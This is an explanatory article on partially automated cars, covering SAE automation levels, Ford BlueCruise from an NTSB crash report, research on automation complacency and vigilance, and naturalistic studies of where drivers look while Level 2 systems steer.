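# Shared control between driver and car, automation complacency, and the comparison with weapons

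## How driving is divided between a person and a car

A partly automated car can steer and hold its speed for long stretches, but it still needs a person in the driving seat to watch the road and step in when the technology falls short. Such cars lie between ordinary cars and the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in some American and Chinese cities. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at the University of South Carolina, calls this range the "mushy middle" of automation. Its central difficulty is that people tend to stop watching machines that nearly always work, a problem seen earlier in cockpits and control rooms. In 2016 Smith also considered how people and machines might share control of weapons, and raised the possibility that each could hold a veto over an attack.

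### The parts of the driving task

Driving combines several jobs. Steering keeps the car in its lane and takes it round bends. Speed control uses the accelerator and brake to hold a pace and keep a gap to the car in front. Another job is to watch for hazards, such as a lorry stopped beyond a crest or a lane that ends at roadworks, and respond by braking, swerving or waiting. The last is fallback, which means bringing the car to safety when the person or system driving cannot go on, perhaps because a sensor has failed or snow has covered the lane markings.

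SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does these jobs. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
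| 1: driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, on request or after a failure | Set conditions |
| 4: high automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5: full automation | Car | Car | Car | Everywhere |

A level describes a feature while it is running, so one car can operate at Levels 0, 1 and 2 during a single trip. The level also describes who must do a task, even if the car can do part of it. Many Level 2 cars brake for slower traffic, for example, but SAE considers their ability to detect and respond to hazards limited. The driver remains responsible for that task because nobody can rely on the car to handle every hazard.

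Automatic emergency braking is Level 0. Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, that automation in this sense means doing part of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking lasts a moment and then leaves the driver with the whole task. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, is Level 1, and so is lane centering, which steers continuously to hold the middle of the lane. Used together, they are a Level 2 system.

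The levels do not specify who is "in control", and SAE left the word out on purpose. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, points out that an engineer who hears it may picture a loop of sensors and actuators, while a lawyer thinks of authority granted to an agent and the public thinks of runaway cars. To control something can mean to check it or to commandeer it. Because of this ambiguity, some Europeans worried that automated cars would be held up by two road traffic treaties, of 1949 and 1968, which require that drivers be able to control their vehicles at all times. States later amended one of the treaties, and the new wording suggests that a driver who can override a system or switch it off still meets the requirement. Smith adds that being able to control a car differs from exercising control over it. A Level 2 driver, for example, is able to control the car for the whole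 trip but may exercise very little control.

### Why Levels 2 and 3 are the difficult ones

At Level 1 the driver still either steers or works the pedals. A driver who steers while the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead has to watch the road, because the car drifts towards the lane line after a few seconds' inattention. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

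At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the person watches the road. The person has to follow the traffic as closely as before, despite having nothing to do about it for minutes or hours, and has to notice without any prompt when the car is about to make a mistake. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must resume driving within a stated time when the car issues a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale, gave drivers ten seconds, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars. In that time, the driver has to make sense of traffic that he or she has not been following.

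Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) argue in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* that drivers learn to rely on a system that copes with most situations, even in those it cannot handle. As the system improves, the driver becomes an inactive backup. People perform best under a moderate workload. Monitoring a competent machine gives them too little to do, so they grow bored and sleepy, and suddenly having to take over can overload them.

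Drivers can also lose track of which tasks the car is handling, a problem called mode confusion. At these levels, the automation's availability depends on the type of road, the weather and the condition of the markings, so the division of tasks can change several times in one journey. An overnight software update can change it again. Van Nes and colleagues make a conceptual argument and rely on other people's experiments for the psychology. They count Level 4 as an intermediate level, presumably because the owner of a private Level 4 car would still have to drive wherever the system does not work.

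### Sharing and trading

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank named two ways a person and a computer can divide a task: shared control, where both work on it at once, and traded control, where they take turns.

Control is shared when a motor nudges the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver is also turning it. Adaptive cruise control is an example of trading, because the driver hands over the speed, supervises, and takes it back by pressing the brake. The distinction applies to each task separately, so a driver can share the steering and trade the speed on the same stretch of road. Emergency braking is also trading, but the car starts it without the driver's approval. A chime that warns of a car in the blind spot is neither sharing nor trading, because the driver still does all the steering.

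In ordinary speech, a driver and a car "share" the driving whenever the trip needs both of them. By Sheridan and Verplank's definition, most of that is trading, in which one hands a task to the other and may have to take it back. In a hands-free Level 2 car, the driver delegates steering and speed and supervises the car. At Level 3, the driver delegates the supervision too. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy because the risks of trading control may differ from the risks of a driver and car steering at the same time.

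### Where "mushy middle" comes from

The phrase "mushy middle" reached print through journalists who interviewed Smith, and its first use is hard to date. The fullest version is in *"Mushy Middle" Threatens Driverless Roadways*, an undated press item from Stanford CIS, the law school centre with which Smith is affiliated. Smith there describes a person who is "disengaged enough to be really distracted" but still has to do some critical part of the driving. *Sidestepping the ‘mushy middle’ of autonomous vehicles*, a column in the trucking magazine Overdrive, takes the phrase from the *Wall Street Journal*, where Smith added, "It's dangerous when people feel safer than they actually are." The column is also undated, but it refers back to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and mentions two more deaths "this year", so it is probably from 2018.

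Overdrive equates the mushy middle with Level 3 and reports a view then current in the truck industry that developers should skip that level. Smith's description is broader because it centers on the mismatch between how engaged people are and how much the car still depends on them. That mismatch is at least as sharp at Level 2, where the driver's duty is continuous. The phrase is best taken to cover every arrangement in which driver and car divide the driving, at the same time or in turn, and the car still depends on the person.

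### One motorway trip

A person and a car can divide the driving finely within a single journey. One example is BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined in detail after two fatal collisions in 2024. The description below comes from the NTSB's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), and applies to a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E.

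On the slip road, the driver does everything, except that the car may sound a collision warning or brake in an emergency.

Once in lane, the driver switches BlueCruise on, but it engages only if it detects lane markings on both sides, the car is centred between them, a camera on the steering column detects that the driver is looking ahead, and the wheel senses a hand. Hands-free driving also requires a subscription and a "Blue Zone", Ford's name for motorways that it has approved and for which the car holds detailed maps. When the hands-free symbol lights up, the driver lets go of the wheel. The car then controls steering and speed, up to 80 mph. The driver does everything else and can override the car at any moment. A light correction of the wheel within the lane does not switch the system off, so driver and car may share control of the steering for a second or two.

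Ford's cruise control slows for a slower lorry ahead, but above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, such as a broken-down car in the lane. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for bridges and road signs that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. Emergency braking might still act, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to do so at high speed in the dark. The car does not warn the driver that it is leaving this hazard to them. An error that comes without warning and that only a watching person can catch is called a silent failure. Avoiding a crash then depends on a driver who may have had nothing to do for half an hour.

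If the driver presses the accelerator to go faster than 80 mph, BlueCruise automatically switches to its hands-required mode. The car still steers, but the driver must now hold the wheel as evidence of paying attention, and a warning appears after 15 seconds with no hand on it. The driver's duty to watch the road is the same in both modes. A different icon on the instrument panel shows that the mode has changed.

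Later the driver looks down at a phone. After the driver has looked away for five seconds straight, the car shows an alert and sounds a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts grow more urgent, with a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a standstill if it cannot detect the lane lines. The car overrides the driver because the driver has stopped doing the one job left to a person. If the driver looks up in time, the trip continues as before, and at the exit the driver takes the wheel and does all the driving again.

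On real trips, control can change more often than on this one. For one of the two crashes, in San Antonio, Ford's records cover about ten minutes of the car's last trip and stop five and a half minutes before the collision. In those ten minutes, the car switched repeatedly between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. BlueCruise went from hands-free to hands-required twice, and both times the driver's hands were back on the wheel within two seconds.

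The NTSB describes the driver's main role in a Level 2 car as that of an "automation monitor", but the driver is still legally responsible for the driving. At Level 3, the manufacturer is responsible while the system is on. S&P Global (2026) lists this as one of the reasons BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are backing away from Level 3.

### How common these cars are

NTSB estimates that, in the United States, more than half of new cars from the large manufacturers can drive at Level 2. It bases this on *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and nine carmakers. The nine account for about 80% of the American market and do not include Tesla. Of their 2023 models built by the end of July 2023, 54% had lane centering and 68% had adaptive cruise control. NTSB reasons that cars with lane centering also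 have adaptive cruise control, and that the two together amount to Level 2.

PARTS itself gives a lower figure: 33.8% of 2023 models had a system that runs both functions together, the only category it classes as Level 2. Some manufacturers list lane centering as a separate feature, which may account for much of the gap, and the manufacturers categorized their own systems. A safer estimate for that model year is between a third and a little over half. Either figure shows clear growth, since none of the 2016 models had the combined system.

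Newer figures are higher. According to the IEA, about half of all new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 automation, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Most of these cars still require the driver's hands on the wheel. Cars with more advanced systems that can work hands-free, which the industry calls Level 2+, made up 10% of sales in China and 6% in the United States. S&P Global notes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving, so the Chinese share counts cars with a capability that drivers there may not legally use.

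China has moved fastest in adopting combined driver assistance. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars there have it this year, and more than 30% can also follow a navigation route. Li's *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* (2026) reports that binding safety standards for these systems take effect in January 2027 and are stricter than the international rules.

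Adaptive cruise control with lane centering is much more common in new cars than in all cars on the road. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, and the National Safety Council cites an insurance industry forecast that only 24% of registered vehicles in the United States will have the feature by 2029.

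## Why people stop watching a reliable machine

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch a system that hardly ever makes a mistake and step in when it does. Psychologists studied this kind of monitoring long before cars could steer themselves, first in radar operators and later in pilots and chemical plant staff. People do it badly for several reasons, which build on one another. Their attention fades over a long watch and shifts to other tasks. Someone who is not acting soon loses track of the situation, and after months without practice may also lose some of the skill needed to take over.

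### Long watches for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols failed to notice submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their work with a blank clock face on which a pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see, yet after about half an hour people began to miss more of them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

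A watcher may miss a signal because they have become worse at telling it from its background, or because they see as well as before but need stronger evidence before responding. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online reference entry, Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people get worse at telling signals from background only when the task loads their memory and presents events quickly. In slower tasks they mostly become more reluctant to respond, because someone who has seen nothing for an hour has good reason to doubt the next faint sign. Watching motorway traffic probably involves some of both.

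Watching a reliable machine is also hard work. In one simulator experiment, people sat in a partly automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer as the drive went on, and fewer still when the experimenters made the monitoring more demanding. They also reported a high workload and stress. One explanation is that continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention.

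Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, start from a nearly opposite idea, malleable attentional resource theory, which holds that a person's attention expands and contracts with the task's demands. A driver with little to do then has less attention available when something happens. Both accounts predict that the driver will miss things, but this one suggests giving the driver something to do, rather than the rest that would restore depleted attention.

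### When the person has other things to do

Mackworth's watchers had a single task, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had several, as pilots do. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person had to catch.

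For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people with the changeable one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues presented the results as the first empirical evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Complacency here means watching an automated system too little because it usually works, and so missing its failures or noticing them late.

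The constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, so steadiness, and not just high quality, seems to have dulled the group's attention. Nobody would want to buy a car that alternated between driving well and driving badly, even though it might keep its driver more alert.

The single-task result applies to Level 2 only when drivers do nothing but watch, which is officially their only task. But drivers also use their phones, hold conversations or think about problems at work. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually.

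The 1993 experiment is a limited guide to motorway driving. The failures had to fit into half-hour sessions, so they happened far more often than they would on the road, and participants had to do the extra tasks. Not every experiment finds the effect. In a simulated air traffic control task, people were no worse at detecting conflicts that a computer aid had missed than at detecting the same conflicts with no aid.

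In 2010 Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey explained the accumulated findings in terms of attention. A person with several tasks has to ration attention, and the automated task seems to need it least. The person checks the machine, finds nothing wrong, and learns that the check was unnecessary. With each repetition, the person shifts more attention to the tasks that visibly suffer without it. Noticing a failure reverses this process for a while, but a failure that goes unnoticed and does no harm leaves it unchanged. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. By attention they mean more than where a person looks, because people can look straight at a display and fail to take in what it shows.

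*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) offers a notation that makes this drift easier to describe. Alpha is the driver's level of monitoring. At alpha = 1 the driver is fully aware of what is going on, and at alpha = 0, for example when asleep, the driver takes in nothing from the road. A car that controls both steering and speed is in State 3 if alpha stays at 1, State 4 if alpha is between 0 and 1, and State 5 if alpha is 0, though the software is the same in all three.

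These states describe what the driver is actually doing, which may differ from what the SAE level requires. If the driver of a Level 2 car stops watching the road, the car is still Level 2, but the driver is treating it as more capable than that. The change may not show on the dashboard or on the road.

### Losing track and losing skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, is the best-known statement of the wider problem. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

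Bainbridge thought the monitoring was close to impossible. If people cannot watch for rare events for much longer than half an hour, an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place, it is a weak basis for judging the results.

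Taking over is also difficult because an operator makes decisions using an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has little information to go on. A driver needs a simpler picture, but may have only seconds to build it.

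Physical skill also deteriorates without use, particularly the sense of how strongly to act and when. A rusty operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. It is then hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the operator has misjudged the controls. A takeover also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

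Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. A steering system that counters a steady pull to one side, for example, could keep a driver from feeling that a tyre is losing air. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But making them fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting them. She recommended practice instead, either through a spell of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training, yet car buyers usually get no training.

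Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with other people's studies, and the studies of skill concern plant operators. Most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand in town and on small roads, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of an operator who only monitors. A new driver who learns with the automation switched on is closer to the later generations of operators Bainbridge had in mind.

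Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a similar sequence in cars. Drivers monitor less and so lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the car and the surrounding traffic are doing. Drowsiness and loss of skill can follow with longer use. Their own simulator experiment bears on the early part of this sequence. Drivers completed two automated drives in which the system failed without warning. In one they only had to watch the road, and the experimenters kept their eyes there by having them read out messages on roadside signs. In the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. Drivers took longer to regain control when they had been doing the search task, and the car left its lane more often. Their eyes jumped erratically between the road and the dashboard, presumably because they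 were trying to work out what had happened.

### More automation, worse recovery

A failure seems to do more harm when the machine has taken over more of the work. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that tested this idea, known as the lumberjack hypothesis after the saying that taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the automated systems by how much they did for the person and by how well people performed with them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far the two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsened with every step.

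While the automation worked, more of it meant better performance, with an average tau of +0.51. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, more automation meant worse performance (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation rose (−0.29). The contrast was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after that point, tau was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 for recovery after a breakdown. The analysts suggest that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation. A Level 2 car is well past that point, since it both selects the steering and braking and carries them out.

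These figures show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes and the analysts had to work from rankings. Only nine experiments measured recovery after a breakdown, and some of those found no decline. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones. Their objection applies less to driving, which is less complex than running a large industrial plant, but a busy motorway is still much messier than most laboratory tasks.

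Lu and colleagues report other researchers' argument that the middle levels of automation are the most dangerous, because a person still has to monitor the car. This can be true even if each step up in automation makes recovery worse. A passenger in a Level 4 car would be even less ready to take over than a Level 2 driver, but the car does not need the passenger to do so.

### Complacency, bias, trust and fatigue

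A driver can rely too much on a car for several different reasons, though people often call every such case "complacency."

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A driver who changes lane without looking over a shoulder because the blind-spot warning did not go off has made what psychologists call an error of omission. One who follows the car's suggestion to overtake when the lane is not clear has made an error of commission. Complacency means failing to watch the machine itself, such as not noticing that the car has begun to follow the wrong lane marking. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, since in both the person gives too little attention to evidence that would reveal the error. The separate terms are still useful because automation bias can affect a two-second decision, without a long period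 of supervision beforehand.

Trust is an attitude that makes it easier to look away, whereas complacency shows in what the driver does. A driver may trust the car entirely and still watch the road out of habit or fear of the law, or may distrust it and answer a message anyway.

Passive fatigue is a state of the person that develops during long, monotonous monitoring with little to do, whereas active fatigue comes from continuous effort such as driving through heavy traffic. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, also distinguish fatigue from sleepiness, which comes from lost sleep and the body clock. A well-rested driver can therefore develop passive fatigue in the middle of the morning. Cockram and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can set in after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. Fatigue and complacency may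 both cause a driver to miss a hazard, but a fatigued driver can miss it while trying hard to watch.

Railways offer a close parallel to Level 2. On some lines the train accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver supervises and handles the unexpected. Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reported more fatigue under this arrangement than at the next higher grade of automation, even though their workload was lower. They also describe an old problem with the pedals and buttons that train drivers must press at intervals to prove they are awake. Drivers learn to press them automatically and can keep doing so correctly while inattentive.

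Measuring the state directly is difficult too. Bosch and colleagues fitted sensors to 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real train, and compared their drives before and after an hour-long memory task designed to tire them. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings, but brain activity, blink duration and the drivers' behaviour showed no clear pattern. The samples were small, and a demanding memory task is a questionable way to induce fatigue that supposedly comes from having too little to do.

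### How much watching is enough?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone monitoring several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who monitors perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Missing a failure therefore does not prove that the person was watching too little. To show that, a researcher needs a standard for how often the person should have looked.

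According to communication theory, if a signal varies no faster than *W* cycles per second, an observer can follow it completely by sampling it 2*W* times per second. If a needle takes at least ten seconds to swing up and back (*W* = 0.1), the observer needs to glance at it every five seconds, and looking more often adds no information. Moray called people "complacent" only if they look less often than the best strategy requires. He called those who look more often sceptical, and those who get it right eutactic. By this reasoning, a person who seldom checks a very reliable machine may be behaving sensibly.

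*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies such a standard to a multi-task flight simulation. The model scored each way of dividing attention and calculated the most efficient, which was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they grew used to the machine. They fell short of the standard, perhaps because they were still learning how to divide their attention.

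Manzey and other colleagues tried another way to meet Moray's demand. They gave people an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify it and counted how many of those the person looked at. By this measure, checking fewer than necessary is complacency whether or not the aid is wrong. The method works best for tasks in which the necessary checks form a definite list.

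Driving has no such list, but a rough standard is possible. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second. If a broken-down vehicle comes into view 200 metres ahead and the driver needs 100 metres to react and stop, the driver must look up within the first 100 metres, or just over three seconds. That limit depends on speed and sight distance, not on how rarely such vehicles appear or how well the car usually handles them.

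Rarity lowers what a driver stands to lose on average by ignoring the limit. A person who looks away for ten seconds on an empty motorway will nearly always come to no harm, and may reasonably think the risk worth taking. But the people in the broken-down vehicle share that risk without having a say in it. Moray's objection shows that a missed hazard is weak evidence of complacency by itself, but it does much less to justify long spells of inattention at motorway speed.

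### Whether the word explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that people mistake for a scientific explanation. Attributing a missed warning to complacency only redescribes it, without identifying a process that anyone could measure. Such labels fit almost any accident, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove them. The psychologist John Flach had warned in 1995 of similar circular reasoning about situation awareness, in which investigators infer from an operator's error that the operator had lost awareness, then cite that loss as the cause of the error.

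Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure each of these separately from performance. For example, an experimenter can pause a simulation before anything has gone wrong and ask a pilot where the other aircraft are. The concepts also lead to predictions that could fail. The 1993 experiment would have counted against the attention account if constant reliability had made no difference to detection, or if it had reduced detection just as much when people had only one task.

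The reply works for experiments that compare groups and measure attention independently. It is weaker for a crash report whose only evidence of complacency is that the driver failed to brake. Using complacency to explain that failure is circular, unless a camera or another record shows where the driver was looking beforehand.

Dekker returned to the subject in a later article because investigators and courts were accusing operators of "losing situation awareness" as though it were a personal failing. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to that article, keeps the concept but holds that systems lose situation awareness, not people. For a car, this would mean asking what the displays showed the driver and what the car had detected, as well as what the driver knew.

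### Evidence from drivers since 2023

Psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney found that drivers using automation were slower to recognise hazards than people driving by hand. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that the drivers using automation also overestimated their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on drivers to notice their own inattention, because drivers who feel alert have no reason to correct it.

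*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting results on partial automation. Some experiments found that it left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road are also mixed. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how long people drove, how well they knew the system and what the experimenters told them to do.

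Cockram and colleagues studied passive fatigue in a real car rather than a simulator. At a closed track in Australia, 40 people each spent 50 minutes in a prototype Level 3 car that drove monotonous laps. For 25 of them, a voice assistant built on a large language model started a two-minute conversation at the beginning of the sixth lap, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no assistant. From video, interviews and the drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness, the researchers concluded that the conversation helped people stay alert. This fits the idea that attention shrinks when a task demands too little. But the chat was a novelty near the end of a single drive, so it may do less for a commuter who hears similar questions every morning.

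Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, draw a more radical conclusion from four decades of such research. Their "cliff-edge" principle is that designers should hold automation back until it can take over a task completely, and until then use it to support a person who is still doing the work. They observe that manufacturers instead automate whatever they can, and that the people who then prove unprepared to take over usually get the blame. Holding automation back has a drawback, because an imperfect system may still prevent crashes that a tired driver would have had.

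Young and Stanton point to Chu and Liu's review, *Automation Complacency on the Road* (2023). Chu and Liu think the research on complacency is too weak for investigators and courts to use the concept against drivers. Researchers disagree about whether complacency belongs to the individual or to the whole system, and they have no valid measure specific to it and no remedy that clearly prevents it. Chu and Liu add that complacency supposedly grows over weeks and months of trouble-free use, while most of the evidence comes from single-day laboratory sessions. A simulator session can show that a driver's attention lapses, but researchers can only study the habits people form with their own cars on the road.

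## What drivers do when the car steers

Researchers can watch those habits form by recording video, sound and the car's own signals, for anything from days to years, while people drive as they normally would, without an assigned route or task. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) calls this naturalistic driving. Most studies of this kind have found that people look away from the road for longer, and do more things other than driving, while the car steers. It is harder to say how much of this the automation causes and how much danger it adds.

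### How long eyes leave the road

*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) reports on ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate. They used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable with, and the researchers coded their glances from video. The drivers spent 74% of the time looking at the road ahead and 13% at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances, and the longest total time their eyes were off the road in a cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes people more willing to take an occasional very long look away. An average can hide these looks, which give a hazard the most time to develop.

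Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off on the motorway when there was no emergency. They compared glances just before and just after the switch, so the driver, the car and usually the road were the same. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away for longer. Their most frequent and longest glances away were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. The share in manual driving was 4%, according to Ulitskaya (2021), in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. Drivers using Autopilot also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead, such as mirror checks, and did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

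Two seconds is a common threshold because researchers associate longer glances off the road with a higher risk of crashing. But glances are an imperfect measure of attention, and in some Teslas the speed appears only on the central screen, so looking there may be part of driving. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) quotes the researchers as cautioning that looking off the road does not automatically mean inattention. They added that nobody knows how much attention a driver needs with automation on to be as safe as in a conventional car.

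*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) draws on a larger dataset of 10,139 spells of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, which employees drove for work and leisure over three months. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes. Compared with manual driving, the average glance at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control and 20% longer when the car also centred itself in the lane. The odds that a driver would look at the screen for more than two seconds at a stretch were 2.7 times as high with cruise control alone and 3.6 times as high with lane centring added.

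Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 3.6 times the odds is less than 3.6 times as often. If one spell in ten included a long glance in manual driving, the odds would be 1 to 9, and 3.6 times those odds would be 0.4, or about 29 spells in a hundred. The Level 2 result is based on 714 spells, all of which began with the driver touching the screen, so the data exclude phone use. Ebel and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which drivers looked away more often at Level 2, but their average glance was not significantly longer.

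### Whether automation is the cause

Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they tend to do so in slow queues and at steady motorway speed, much less on roads with low limits. People look away more on easy roads even when they are steering, so a simple comparison of automated with manual driving exaggerates the effect of automation. Ebel and colleagues allowed for speed and bends, and found that automation had a larger effect on drivers' behaviour than either. They did not allow for traffic density.

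Comparing drivers before and after they disengage Autopilot partly solves this problem, but drivers usually have a reason for taking over. Someone approaching an exit will watch the road more closely anyway, which makes the preceding minute on Autopilot look worse. Other errors probably make drivers look more attentive than they are. People who know a camera is filming them may behave better than usual, and video coders often cannot see a driver's eyes at night or behind sunglasses.

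The cause matters for deciding whether a Level 2 car is more dangerous than the same car driven by hand. It matters less for deciding whether drivers are supervising the car as they should, since a Level 2 driver has to watch the road even when the driving is easy.

### Habits over several weeks

Psychologists would expect drivers' attention to decline over weeks of trouble-free use. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, tested this by lending a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, which requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. At first, drivers were disengaged about equally often in every mode. After a month, drivers using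 Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, Reagan says in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

With adaptive cruise control alone, drivers were no more disengaged than when driving manually. This fits the idea that drivers who still have to steer also have to keep looking at the road.

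The same researchers extended the trial to 29 drivers in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). They divided the drivers into three groups by when each took part, because Volvo's dealers had twice updated the cars' software. Group A was the 2021 sample. The table shows the share of motorway time that drivers spent on tasks needing the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating, or grooming.

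| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first, spending a smaller share of their time on other activities with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. That share later more than tripled, but the last column gives a reason not to rely heavily on the increases. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so the group's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. A single long meal could noticeably change that percentage.

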